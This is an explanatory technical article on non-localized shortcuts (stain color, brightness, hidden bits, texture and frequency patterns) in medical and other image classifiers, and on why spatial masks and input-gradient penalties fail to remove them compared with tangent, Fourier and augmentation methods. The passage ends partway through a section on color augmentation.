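# Correcting Non-Localized Shortcuts: Color, Texture and Frequency Cues in Image Models

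## What makes a shortcut non-localized?

In histology, the study of tissue under a microscope, neural networks trained on labeled images can classify whether a slide shows cancer. Researchers often test these image classifiers on Camelyon17, a set of lymph node sections from patients with possible metastatic breast cancer. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmark datasets, reports that the sections come from five hospitals. *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (2025) notes that all the hospitals use the same two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, but small differences in the dyes and the procedure give each hospital's images a slightly different color.

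Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used two of these hospitals, one with pinkish images and one with purplish images. In one version of their dataset, they selected images so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. A network can score very well on these images by distinguishing pink from purple, which reflects differences in laboratory equipment. The selection is artificial, but a similar imbalance could arise if one hospital mostly screened healthy people while the other treated breast cancer. The *WILDS* version of the data already has a weaker form of this problem. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, point out that stain color correlates with the tumor label in its training set.

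A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. The artifact is the unwanted cue itself, here the tint. A feature can differ between hospitals without being a shortcut. In one of the three training hospitals, nearly half the patients have later-stage cancer, compared with a smaller share in the other two, and stage correlates with tumor features that a pathologist would want the network to use. Gao and colleagues therefore separate hospital-dependent features that stay predictive at a new hospital from those, like stain color, that do not.

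### A test with a paintbrush

Many corrections begin by marking a region of the image. One can then cover that region or add an input-gradient penalty, a training loss that penalizes the output's sensitivity to pixels marked as irrelevant. A shortcut cue is localized if someone can remove it by changing only a region that holds nothing the task needs. If every region that carries the cue also carries something the task needs, the cue is non-localized, and no spatial mask can separate it from what the task needs.

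Camelyon17 suits the test because its labels depend on only one part of each image. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes each image as a patch of 96 by 96 pixels, labeled by whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain tumor. One could paint the other eight ninths of the patch gray without touching the tissue that decides the label, but the center would still be pink or purple, so the color cue would remain.

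A watermark in a corner is a localized shortcut. Delzer and Bender added one to the lower right of celebrity portraits and tied its opacity to whether the person was smiling. Covering that corner hides the watermark but leaves the mouth visible. Snow behind a wolf, a well-known shortcut for the class "wolf", is also localized, but the mask has to follow the animal's outline in every picture.

Raised brightness is harder. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, trained networks to estimate bone age from hand radiographs and brightened some of the images of a single age class. Their formula replaces each pixel value $v$, on a scale from 0 to 255, with

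$$\min(255,\ (1-\alpha)\,v + 255\,\alpha), \qquad \alpha = 0.3.$$

Black becomes about 77, white stays at 255, and the difference between any two pixels shrinks to 70% of its original value. The change affects the bones as much as the background, so a mask that removed it would also remove the bones.

The same authors hid a text message in photographs of skin lesions. A computer stores each color value as eight bits, and they overwrote the last two or three, depending on the network. Overwriting three bits shifts a value by at most 7 out of 255, which a person hardly sees. The message covers the whole image, including the lesion. Wiping the last three bits of every color value would remove it and leave the lesion looking much the same, but the cue still counts as non-localized because this edit applies to every region. A cue that no mask can isolate may still be separable in some other description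 of the image.

Texture is less clear-cut because whether it is localized depends on the task. Suppose a network recognizes cats by their fur when it should use their shape. Filling the whole body with flat gray would remove the texture and keep the silhouette, but it would also remove the eyes, the muzzle and the folds of the ears. Fur is therefore localized for a task that needs only the silhouette, but not for most real tasks.

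With a scanner's frequency pattern the reason is mathematical. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). For an image $x$ of $M$ by $N$ pixels, the component at frequency $(u,v)$ is

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{m,n} x(m,n)\, e^{-2\pi i\,(um/M + vn/N)},$$

a sum over every pixel. If a scanner leaves a faint regular ripple across the whole picture, blanking the margins weakens that component and leaves the ripple in the anatomy.

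The distinction can affect whether a correction works. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, added artificial cues to chest X-rays and trained networks to detect a collapsed lung. One cue was random noise on every pixel, representing the traces of scanners and protocols, and another was a small square at a varying position, representing hospital tags and medical devices. They measured the gap in detection rate between patients whose images fit the trained correlation and those whose images went against it. When the cue matched the label perfectly, ordinary training gave a gap of at least 0.99 for both cues. CutMix, which replaces part of each training image with a patch from another, reduced the gap for the square to 0.126, but the gap for the noise was still 0.993. Damage from the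 noise itself explains only a small part of this difference, since a network trained without either cue had a gap of 0.131 on noisy images and 0.015 on images with the square.

### Covering the image and sharing its pixels

A shortcut can be large and still be localized, though part of the literature sorts shortcuts by size. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (Müller, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) places logos and watermarks at the local end of a scale, with pastures (for the class "cow") and ambient lighting as global cues. If the test is whether a mask can remove the cue, only the lighting is non-localized, because it falls on the cow itself, while the pasture lies around it.

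A small cue can also fail the test if it overlaps with information the task needs. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) treats such overlap separately from its distinction between well-localized objects, such as band-aids and rulers, and non-localizable artifacts, such as slight shifts in color or brightness. A dermatologist's pen stroke across a lesion takes up few pixels, but they lie on the lesion itself, so deleting them could remove information the diagnosis needs. The paper also describes conceptual entanglement, which concerns the network's internal representation. A melanoma network may represent the colors that indicate a lesion and the natural variation in skin tone in overlapping ways, so that suppressing one disturbs the other. Two features can share pixels without being entangled in this sense.

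Some cues are hard to classify as localized or non-localized. In Delzer and Bender's synthetic Squares dataset, each image has a small red square at a random position. The class depends on the square's brightness, and the shortcut is the background's brightness. This looks like the brightened radiographs because nearly the whole image changes. But the background shares no pixels with the square, so anyone who knows where the square is can mask everything else. Without that knowledge, no fixed mask works because the square's position varies between images.

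Object size is even harder to remove. The Follicles dataset contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, and the task is to tell primordial follicles from growing ones by counting layers of cells. About 80% of the growing follicles are large, compared with 17% of the primordial ones. The surrounding tissue is already masked out, but this doesn't hide size. If anything, it makes size more obvious, because the edge of the mask traces the follicle. Rescaling every follicle to a common diameter would remove the cue, but it would also change all the pixels the task needs.

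The gender of a face can be a shortcut when the task is to recognize blond hair. Delzer and Bender call it the most complex of their cues because it consists of many simpler ones: beard, makeup, hairstyle, chin and eyebrows. Most of these are away from the hair, so an annotator could mask them one at a time, but hairstyle occupies the same region as hair color. Gender is therefore partly localized, and a mask would weaken the shortcut without removing it.

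In medical scans, an annotator may not know which parts of the image to mark. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot identify the features that make this possible, as Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. They divide the images into regions and rank the regions by importance for three networks: the one under examination, one that learned the same task from balanced data, and one that predicts sex. If the first network's ranking resembles the sex predictor's, this is evidence of a shortcut, and the regions that account for the resemblance show whether the shortcut is concentrated or diffuse. The evidence is correlational, but the method does not require anyone to see the cue.

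### Why networks take such cues

When several features predict the label, networks tend to use the one that is simplest to learn. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a clear demonstration by Shah and colleagues (2020). Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, pairing a zero with a car in one class and a one with a truck in the other. Either half alone predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks used only the digit, and swapping the photograph did not change their answers. Larger networks, regularization, adversarial training and combining several networks made no difference.

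Simplicity has a fairly concrete meaning here. According to Refinetti and colleagues (2023), as summarized in *Position* (2026), networks first learn differences between the class averages, then the covariance (how pixel values vary together), and only later more complex statistics. A tint or a rise in brightness shifts the class average, so by this ordering it should be among the first things a network learns. *Position* also allows that networks may instead favor whatever patterns occur most often, and that nature happens to supply many simple ones.

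How simple must the cue be to win? *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a linear model with one valid feature of strength $\beta_c$ and one spurious feature of strength $\beta_s$. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in a fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples, it dominates when

$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c.$$

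At 98%, as in the two-hospital data, the factor in brackets is 0.96, so the cue needs to be only about 4% stronger than the valid feature. At 75%, it would have to be twice as strong. These figures illustrate the trade-off but do not predict what happens on histology slides, because a deep network is not a linear model.

More data can shift the balance. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression: the total cost of a solution is the number of bits needed to describe the model, $L$, plus the number of training examples $N$ times the bits it wastes on each label, $D$. The shortcut has the smaller $L$ and the valid solution the smaller $D$. Setting the two totals equal gives the number of examples at which the valid solution becomes the cheaper one:

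$$N = \frac{L_{\text{valid}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{valid}}}.$$

They tested the idea on colored digits, where the network had to judge whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5 and color was the easy cue. They report that networks changed features along the path the theory predicts. The formula also shows that collecting more images from the same source won't help if color predicts the label as well as shape does, because the denominator is then zero.

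Simple cues also affect the network's internal layers. The numbers a network computes at an intermediate layer are its activations, which form a vector in latent space. The layers that follow, called the model head, turn the activations into a prediction. Boland and colleagues attached small classifiers to successive layers of their networks and found overconfidence in the earliest layers with the noise cue, but mainly in later layers with the squares. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy, 2025) uses "localization" to refer to layers instead of pixels, and finds that shortcut learning is spread across layers, with shallow layers mostly encoding the spurious feature and deeper ones mostly losing the valid one.

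### Why ordinary validation misses them

Developers usually judge a network on validation images set aside from the same collection, so those images share the correlation. A network that classifies the two-hospital images by color alone is right on every image that follows the pattern and wrong on the rest, so its validation accuracy is 98%.

The shortcut shows up in group accuracies, where a group is a combination of class and cue. The four groups here are healthy pink, healthy purple, cancerous pink and cancerous purple. The color-only network scores 100% on two of them and 0% on the other two, so its average group accuracy (the unweighted mean) is 50% and its worst group accuracy is 0%. Computing these measures requires cue labels and enough images in the rare groups. Delzer and Bender's validation set of 200 images has two images in each rare group, so the accuracy there can only be 0,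 50 or 100%. For the final evaluation, they built a balanced test set with 1,700 images per group.

When researchers insert the artifact themselves, they can compare a model's results on a clean test set and a biased one, in which images of every class contain the artifact. One of Dreyer and colleagues' uncorrected networks estimated bone age correctly on 78.8% of clean radiographs and on 49.8% of brightened ones. Stained tissue allows no such clean set, because every slide has some color. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) adds a harsher test, in which every image carries the cue of the opposite class.

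Attribution maps, the usual tool for inspecting how a network reaches its output, don't establish whether it is using a shortcut either. These heatmaps score each pixel by its contribution to the output. For the watermark on the portraits, the map highlights the corner, so the fault is easy to see. For a color cast, it highlights the tissue, as it would if the network were examining the cells. Delzer and Bender say more generally that when cues overlap, a person inspecting these maps may find it hard or impossible to tell which one the network is using.

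## Why do masks and pixel-gradient penalties fail on such cues?

Some correction methods use an attribution map as a training target. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a popular form of the input-gradient penalty. Its map is the input gradient: for each pixel value, the derivative of the output with respect to that value. For $N$ images with $D$ pixel values each and $K$ classes, they minimize

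$$L = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

The first term, labeled "right answers", is the usual classification loss. $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class of image $n$ and 0 for the others, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. The second term, "right reasons", contains the mask $A$, whose entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone has marked pixel value $d$ in image $n$ as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. At marked positions the loss grows with the square of the derivative, so it penalizes the network equally whether brightening the pixel raises or lowers the output. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small, as in ordinary training.

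The penalty shrinks gradients at irrelevant pixels but doesn't enlarge them at relevant ones. Ross and colleagues chose this because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be, and it should often be small for an image far from the decision boundary. They also advise against choosing $\lambda_1$ by validation accuracy, since the validation images may contain the same shortcut. They instead raise it until the first two terms of the loss have similar magnitudes. With a much larger $\lambda_1$, their network did no better than guessing.

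The method works well when the cue occupies its own pixels. In Decoy MNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits, each image has a 4-by-4-pixel gray patch in a random corner. The patch's shade depends on the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A network trained without the penalty reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but 55% on the test images. When the penalty was applied with a mask over the patches, test accuracy returned to about 96%, the level the same architecture reaches on ordinary digits.

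A mask can correct a color shortcut when the shortcut and the intended rule use different pixels. Ross and colleagues built images of 5 by 5 pixels in which two color rules predicted the class equally well: whether the four corners had the same color, and whether three pixels in the top row all had different colors. Their networks consistently learned the corner rule. Penalizing reliance on the corners made them switch to the other rule, but this required masks for about 5% of the images, or 0.2% if every training batch included masked examples.

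### Two masks on a four-pixel image

A very small example shows what goes wrong when the cue and the valid feature share pixels. Suppose an image has four pixels, and a model scores it by

$$s = (x_1 - x_2) + 4\cdot\frac{x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4}{4},$$

where only the contrast $x_1 - x_2$ is a valid reason for the label. The mean brightness is the shortcut. Multiplying out gives $s = 2x_1 + x_3 + x_4$, so the gradient is $(2, 0, 1, 1)$. If a two-class network turns this score into a probability $p$, the derivative in the loss above is the score's derivative times $1-2p$. That factor is the same for all four pixels, so the example can use the gradient of the score directly.

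The gradient has one number per pixel, which is the sum of the two features' contributions. The gradient at pixel 1 is 2 because contrast and brightness each contribute 1. At pixel 2 it is 0 because their contributions cancel, although the model uses that pixel for both features. An attribution map based on this gradient would leave pixel 2 blank.

Since brightness covers the whole image, an annotator might mark all four pixels. To see the effect, give the contrast an adjustable weight $a$ and the sum of the pixels a weight $b$. The gradient becomes $(a+b,\ b-a,\ b,\ b)$, and the penalty is

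$$(a+b)^2 + (b-a)^2 + 2b^2 = 2a^2 + 4b^2 .$$

Both weights add to the penalty, which is zero only if the score doesn't depend on the image. Ross and colleagues note that a mask of all ones encourages small gradients everywhere. This can help a network generalize, but it doesn't target any particular cue.

A full mask can even favor the shortcut. Suppose the cue raises all four pixels by $t$, while the valid feature raises $x_1$ by $t$ and lowers $x_2$ by $t$. To change the score by 1, the model needs $b = 1/(4t)$ if it uses brightness or $a = 1/(2t)$ if it uses the valid feature. Using brightness adds $1/(4t^2)$ to the penalty, half the $1/(2t^2)$ added by using the valid feature. With $d$ pixels instead of four, the penalty for using brightness falls to $1/(dt^2)$. A linear model can therefore use a faint cast over a large image with little penalty, because each pixel needs only a tiny weight.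 Deep networks are not linear, but the calculation fits the result of Dreyer and colleagues, where a penalty with full-image masks left one network's accuracy on brightened radiographs at 49.8%.

The annotator could instead treat pixels 3 and 4 as background and mark only those. The model can then bring the penalty to zero by changing its score to

$$s' = (x_1 - x_2) + 2(x_1 + x_2),$$

whose gradient is $(3, 1, 0, 0)$. If every pixel becomes brighter by $t$, the old score rises by $4t$ and so does the new one. The model now takes the brightness from the object instead of the background, and it depends on the shortcut as much as before. Marking pixels 1 and 2 would be worse, since it would penalize the contrast and leave brightness available from the other two.

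Ross and colleagues also describe a way to build masks without an annotator. They train one network, mark the pixel values whose gradients are at least 67% as large as the largest, and train a second network with a penalty on its gradients at those values. On Decoy MNIST, one round restored normal accuracy. But on stained tissue, the first network may take the color from the same cells a pathologist would examine, and the automatic mask would then cover those cells.

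### Colored digits

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) tested several explanation penalties on a cue of this kind. In its ColorMNIST data, every digit class has its own color during training and the test set inverts the colors, so a network that follows color will do worse than the 10% expected from guessing. The paper also tested the same methods on digits with a gray patch in the corner, and averaged each accuracy over thirty runs.

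| Training method | Accuracy with colored digits | Accuracy with corner patches |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| Squared input gradients (Ross and colleagues) | 0.2% | 99.0% |
| Expected Gradients | 10.0% | 97.8% |
| Contextual decomposition | 31.0% | 97.2% |

The gradient penalty was the best of the four methods on the patches but had no effect on the colors. Expected Gradients, another gradient-based attribution method, scored higher on the colors, at 10%, but only when the penalty was strong enough to make the network give the same answer for every image. A constant answer is the one sure way to satisfy a penalty on all sensitivity, as in the four-pixel example. Rieger and colleagues also tried penalizing differences between the attributions of the red, green and blue channels, but this also did no better than guessing.

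Their own method uses contextual decomposition, which splits a network's class scores into $\beta$, the contribution of a chosen group of pixels, and $\gamma$, everything else. It computes this split layer by layer as the image passes through the network. Training then penalizes the distance between $\beta$ and a target value, which is zero for a group that should have no influence.

For the colored digits, the researchers chose single pixels as the groups. A single pixel has a color but no shape, because a stroke or a loop exists only in the relation between several pixels. If no pixel may contribute anything on its own, the network can't add up evidence from individual red pixels, but it can still use combinations of pixels. The researchers only needed to penalize a sample of pixels in each batch, drawn according to where the training digits usually have ink.

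An input gradient instead measures the effect of changing one pixel while the rest of the digit stays in place, so it includes the pixel's role in a stroke as well as its color. This is probably why the two penalties behaved so differently, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. The single-pixel penalty also depends on the network being nonlinear. It would not help the four-pixel model, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ contribute to the contrast separately, because it would suppress their contributions along with the brightness.

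An accuracy of 31% is well above guessing but far below what a digit classifier should achieve. Rieger and colleagues say that the method only partially moves the network from color to shape. They also call the task a toy, since converting the images to grayscale would solve it. A developer can use the method without knowing which color goes with which class, but has to know that single pixels contain the cue and not the valid feature. That would be a risky assumption in histology, where the darkness of a single stained pixel may be informative.

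Gradient penalties can also fail for reasons other than shared pixels. The same paper applied the penalty of Ross and colleagues to photographs of skin lesions, where colored patches appear beside about half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. Although these patches are localized, the penalty reduced the network's area under the ROC curve (the chance that a random malignant image scores above a random benign one) from 0.87 to 0.75 on images without patches. Optimizing a gradient penalty requires the gradient of a gradient, which takes a lot of memory, so the researchers had to use batches of 16 images and could not search widely for good settings. Better tuning might have helped here, but it cannot make a mask separate color from shape.

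### The right place for the wrong reason

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, also trained a network on digits with class-specific colors. It classified a zero as a nine because the zero had the color of the nines. The explanation heatmap covered the zero, so an annotator asked whether the network was looking at the correct part of the image would have said yes.

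They then built CLEVR-Hans3, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. A scene belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is gray in all training and validation images of this class, but its color is random in the test images. In the second class, the material of a small sphere is a similar shortcut, and the third class has no shortcut. A convolutional network reached 99.6% accuracy on the validation images and 70.3% on the test images. The gray cube caused most of this drop.

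To correct the network, Stammer and colleagues gave it accurate outlines of the objects that matter in each training scene. Unlike the loss of Ross and colleagues, theirs used Grad-CAM, a coarser heatmap computed from the last convolutional layer, and pulled this heatmap toward the relevant objects instead of only shrinking it elsewhere. The new heatmaps highlighted the right objects, but test accuracy rose only from 70.3% to 70.8%. The cube was already the right place to look, and its outline didn't show whether to use its shape or its color.

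Outlines helped more on a larger version with seven classes, where they raised test accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%. This is perhaps because the network had partly relied on the wrong objects there, which an outline can correct. Validation accuracy was still about 96%, so some of the gap between validation and test accuracy remained.

The researchers got better results by changing the input to the classifier. A first module converts the scene into a table with one row per object and columns for its shape, size, material, color and position. A second module classifies the scene from the table. They applied the penalty of Ross and colleagues to this second module, with the single rule that the entry "gray" should not matter in any image. Test accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%.

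Accuracy across all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the classes are equally large, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. The size of this drop is uncertain because results varied widely between the five runs, with standard deviations of 6 to 10 points after most of these changes. Giving the model the complete class rules as feedback raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

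The loss that fails with a mask over a gray cube can therefore work when "gray" has its own coordinate. This requires a module that can already recognize the cue. Stammer and colleagues trained theirs on the original CLEVR scenes, which come with labels for every attribute of every object. A developer working with microscope slides has no such label for "stained in the second hospital".

### Derivatives along a transformation

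The developer doesn't need a full table of attributes if they can describe how the cue changes an image. In the four-pixel example, brightening moves the image in the direction $(1,1,1,1)$. The derivative of the score in that direction is the sum of the gradient's entries, $2+0+1+1 = 4$. All of it comes from brightness, since the contrast contributes $1-1=0$. With adjustable weights the derivative is $4b$, so squaring it gives a penalty of $16b^2$, which doesn't contain $a$. Minimizing this penalty removes the shortcut without affecting the contrast. The penalty also detects the model that got around the background mask, because $3+1+0+0$ is also 4.

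The separation is clean because the contrast stays the same when every pixel brightens equally. If the valid feature were $x_1$ alone, the derivative would include it too, and the model could keep using $x_1$ only by comparing it with another pixel. A direction can separate features that share pixels if the valid feature doesn't change along it.

Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1991), in *Tangent Prop*, developed the general method for character recognition, where a small shift, rotation or change of size should not alter the answer. Let $T(x,\alpha)$ be the image $x$ after a transformation of strength $\alpha$, with $T(x,0)=x$. The tangent vector is the direction in which the image starts to move,

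$$v(x) = \frac{\partial T(x,\alpha)}{\partial \alpha}\Big|_{\alpha=0},$$

and training adds the penalty

$$\lambda\sum_n \big(\nabla_x f(x_n)\cdot v(x_n)\big)^2 .$$

This formula has no mask, but the developer must supply the transformation, and the penalty depends on its exact form. For example, the formula used to brighten the hand radiographs amounts to $T(x,\alpha) = x + \alpha(255 - x)$, so the tangent vector is $255 - x$. Along this direction the contrast $x_1 - x_2$ has the derivative $-(x_1-x_2)$, because this kind of brightening also reduces differences between pixels. A penalty along the true direction would therefore discourage some reliance on contrast, while one along $(1,1,1,1)$, the direction for adding a constant, would miss part of the artifact.

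A transformation with several parameters needs several tangent vectors. A related patent, *Training system for neural networks*, explains that two are enough for all translations of a flat image and that, in general, $n$ are enough for a surface of $n$ dimensions. A uniform color cast has three parameters, the shifts in red, green and blue, so three vectors would cover every possible cast, and the developer needn't know which tint goes with which class. But this also makes the network insensitive to all overall color, including any that is medically meaningful. *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) names the extra computation as the main practical drawback and adds that less basic transformations may need their own code.

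The method suits changes in color and brightness better than the movements it was designed for. A tangent vector approximates a change to the image as a straight line, and *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) recommends against using one for translations because pixel values in real images vary irregularly from one place to the next. Adding a constant to every pixel moves the image in a straight line through pixel space, at least until some values reach the limit of 255.

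However, the network's response along that line need not be straight. A network might output 0 whenever the mean brightness is below 100 and 1 whenever it is above 150, with a smooth rise in between. If images in one class have a mean of 80 and images in the other have a mean of 170, the derivative with respect to brightness is zero at every training image. The penalty is therefore zero too, although the network uses only brightness. Every penalty on derivatives can miss a shortcut in this way, including the one with masks. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients are only a first-order description of a model and can vanish far from the decision boundary. One could instead measure the derivative at several strengths of the cue between the two classes, or compare the outputs for an image before and after the full change.

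### Penalizing frequencies

When the artifact is a scanner's ripple, a developer may know its frequency without knowing its exact position in each image. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, describe a penalty for sensitivity to chosen frequencies. It relies on a property of the Fourier transform $\mathcal F$. If the transform is scaled so that it preserves lengths, then

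$$\nabla_{x_f} f = \mathcal F(\nabla_x f), \qquad x_f = \mathcal F(x).$$

Applying $\mathcal F$ to the pixel gradient gives the sensitivity to each wave. The image is $\mathcal F^{-1}x_f$, so by the chain rule, differentiating with respect to $x_f$ multiplies the pixel gradient by the adjoint (conjugate transpose) of $\mathcal F^{-1}$. If the transform preserves length, this adjoint is $\mathcal F$.

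Changing coordinates separates brightness from contrast in the four-pixel gradient $(2,0,1,1)$. Its squared entries add up to 6. If the pixels lie in a row, the squared entries of its Fourier transform are 4 at frequency zero and 0.5, 1 and 0.5 at the other three frequencies. These also add up to 6, but the 4 is due entirely to brightness and the remaining 2 to contrast. The pixel gradient contains the same information, but spreads it over entries that a mask can only keep or penalize one at a time.

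For real images, Krishnamachari and colleagues group the frequencies into rings, from broad waves to fine detail, and compute the share $P_k$ of the gradient's total power in each ring $k$. The penalty is the sum of the shares in the rings the network should ignore. To make a network rely on low frequencies in images of $N$ by $N$ pixels, for example, they penalize

$$\sum_{k>N/6}P_k .$$

Because these are shares, making the network less sensitive to everything doesn't reduce the penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't push the network toward a constant answer, as a full pixel mask does, and it may make the network more sensitive to the permitted frequencies.

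They tested the penalty on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network had 94.9% accuracy on normal images and 18.6% after a filter removed all but the lowest frequencies. With the low-frequency penalty, accuracy on the filtered images was 78.3%. Accuracy on normal images fell to 87.1%, since fine detail is useful for this task. This drop was larger on CIFAR-100, from 76.2% to 62.5%, and negligible on larger photographs from 25 ImageNet classes (84.6% against 84.4%).

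These experiments show that the penalty can change which frequencies a network uses, but not that it removes a shortcut, because no frequency in the training images was deliberately tied to a class. A ring is also too coarse to isolate a scanner artifact. A ripple may occupy one frequency in one orientation, while its ring contains waves of similar width in all orientations, some of which may belong to the anatomy. A penalty on a single frequency is mathematically possible, but the paper tests only whole bands.

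The published version would miss the cues in the earlier examples altogether. It leaves out frequency zero, where uniform brightness lies, and averages the gradient over the three color channels before the transform. A network that compares red with blue can have gradients of opposite sign in those channels, which cancel in the average. Consistent with this, the ordinary network lost 4.8 percentage points of accuracy on artificially brightened photographs, and eight networks with different frequency penalties lost between 3.9 and 6.4. Including frequency zero separately for each channel would fix the omission, but for a uniform cast this is the same as penalizing the derivative along three constant color shifts.

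The developer also has to choose the frequency band. Krishnamachari and colleagues suggest comparing the options on labeled images from the place where the network will be used or, if there are none, relying on prior knowledge of the task. They say that choosing without such labels is generally an unsolved problem. For a scanner artifact, the developer has to know which frequencies the scanner adds and whether the diagnosis can be made without them.

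## When does randomizing color stop a model from relying on it?

Penalties act on the loss and leave the training images as they are. A developer can instead change the images so that the cue stops predicting the label. Suppose a program gives each image a random tint every time the network sees it. If the final tint is unrelated to the class, the network gains nothing by using it. The argument has three premises:

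1. The transformation changes the cue and nothing that the task needs.
2. The program chooses the transformation independently of the label.
3. The changes cover the cue's whole range, so that nobody could infer the original tint from the final one.

If all three hold, the cue no longer predicts the label in the images the network trains on.

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, put this argument in causal terms. In their model, a hidden common cause affects both the domain $d$, here the hospital, and the label $y$. A region's screening program, for example, might influence both which hospital takes a sample and how likely the sample is to contain cancer. The domain determines some features $h_d$, such as color, and the label determines others, $h_y$, such as cell shape. Together they produce the image, $x = f(h_d, h_y)$. To break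 the link between color and cancer, someone would have to intervene in the world, for instance by sending each tissue sample to a random laboratory for staining. Altering existing images, known as data augmentation, can stand in for this intervention if

$$\text{aug}\big(f(h_d,h_y)\big) = f\big(\text{do}(h_d),\,h_y\big).$$

The left side of the equation is an existing image after the program has recolored it. The right side is the image that would have resulted from changing $h_d$ and leaving $h_y$ alone. The equation formalizes the first premise. Shifting the hue of a colored digit satisfies it, because the shift rotates every hue by the same angle and leaves the strokes in place. But a shift of one degree satisfies it too, so the equation doesn't guarantee the third premise.

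The second premise can fail by accident. If a team has few cancer images and adds recolored copies of only those, unusual colors become a sign of cancer in the training data.

Ilse and colleagues also simulated cases where the premises only partly hold. Each example had five features that depended on the domain and five that depended on the label. Adding random noise to all five domain features lowered the error to that of a model that used only the label features. Adding noise to three of the five was enough to beat ordinary training. Under some conditions, augmentation helped even when it also damaged label features.

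They then tested colored digits with two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a network that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Color agreed with the label in 80 to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave 17.1% test accuracy, while training with random shifts in hue and position gave 74.1%, close to the 75% maximum.

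The researchers chose these two transformations from a list of ten by training a network to predict the domain from augmented images and keeping the transformations that made its predictions worst. Using all ten together reduced accuracy to 65.4%, probably because some combinations damage the digit's shape. In a test with photographs and drawings, random rotation alone was harmful. A rotated dog is still a dog, but dogs are usually upright, and rotation removes that clue. To satisfy the first premise, a transformation must therefore preserve both the label and the features that predict it.

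### Two classes on a color wheel

Hue is an angle on a color wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Suppose one class contains only red images and the other only green ones, and a program shifts each image's hue by an angle chosen uniformly at random between $-w$ and $w$.

With $w = 30°$, the red images have hues between −30° and 30° and the green ones between 90° and 150°. The ranges don't overlap, so a network can still classify every image by hue, even though the colors are more varied.

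With $w = 90°$, the ranges are −90° to 90° and 30° to 210°. They overlap only between 30° and 90°, which is a third of each range. Hue still identifies the class of the other two thirds of the images. A network that classifies these by hue and guesses on the rest is right 83% of the time.

With $w = 180°$, every final hue is equally likely in both classes, and hue alone gives 50%. In general, the share of images that give away their class is

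$$g(w) = \begin{cases} 1 & w \le 60° \\ 60°/w & 60° \le w \le 120° \\ 180°/w - 1 & 120° \le w \le 180°. \end{cases}$$

Even at ±150°, one image in five still gives away its class.

A network doesn't necessarily use the color information that remains after randomization. In the linear model with the condition $\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c$, a cue that is right 83% of the time has to be 1.5 times as strong as the valid feature to dominate it. Partial randomization may therefore be enough when the valid feature is easy to learn, but the range of the shifts alone isn't sufficient to determine this.

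Unlike hue, brightness, saturation and the amount of dye in a tissue section do not wrap around. If two classes differ by $\Delta$ in the amount of dye, and the program adds a random amount between $-w$ and $w$, the share of images whose class can still be identified from the dye is $\Delta/(2w)$ once $w$ exceeds $\Delta/2$. This share shrinks as $w$ grows but never reaches zero, and a very large $w$ creates images that no laboratory would produce. The program could replace the original amount with a random one instead of shifting it, but it would have to measure the original amount first.

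### Four ways to change the colors

Color jitter changes an image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue by new random amounts each time the image is used in training. To change brightness, it multiplies all pixel values by a random factor. For contrast, it moves them toward or away from their average, and for saturation, it moves each pixel toward or away from a gray of equal brightness. For hue, it converts the colors to hue angles, adds a random angle and converts them back.

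Because the hue shift is the same for every pixel, it preserves differences between pixels. In stained tissue, hematoxylin colors the cell nuclei blue and eosin colors most of the rest pink. If one hospital's slides have a larger difference between this blue and pink, shifting the hue by any amount leaves that difference in place, and a network can use it to recognize the hospital.

Grayscale conversion replaces the three color values of a pixel with one weighted sum, usually

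$$Y = 0.299\,R + 0.587\,G + 0.114\,B.$$

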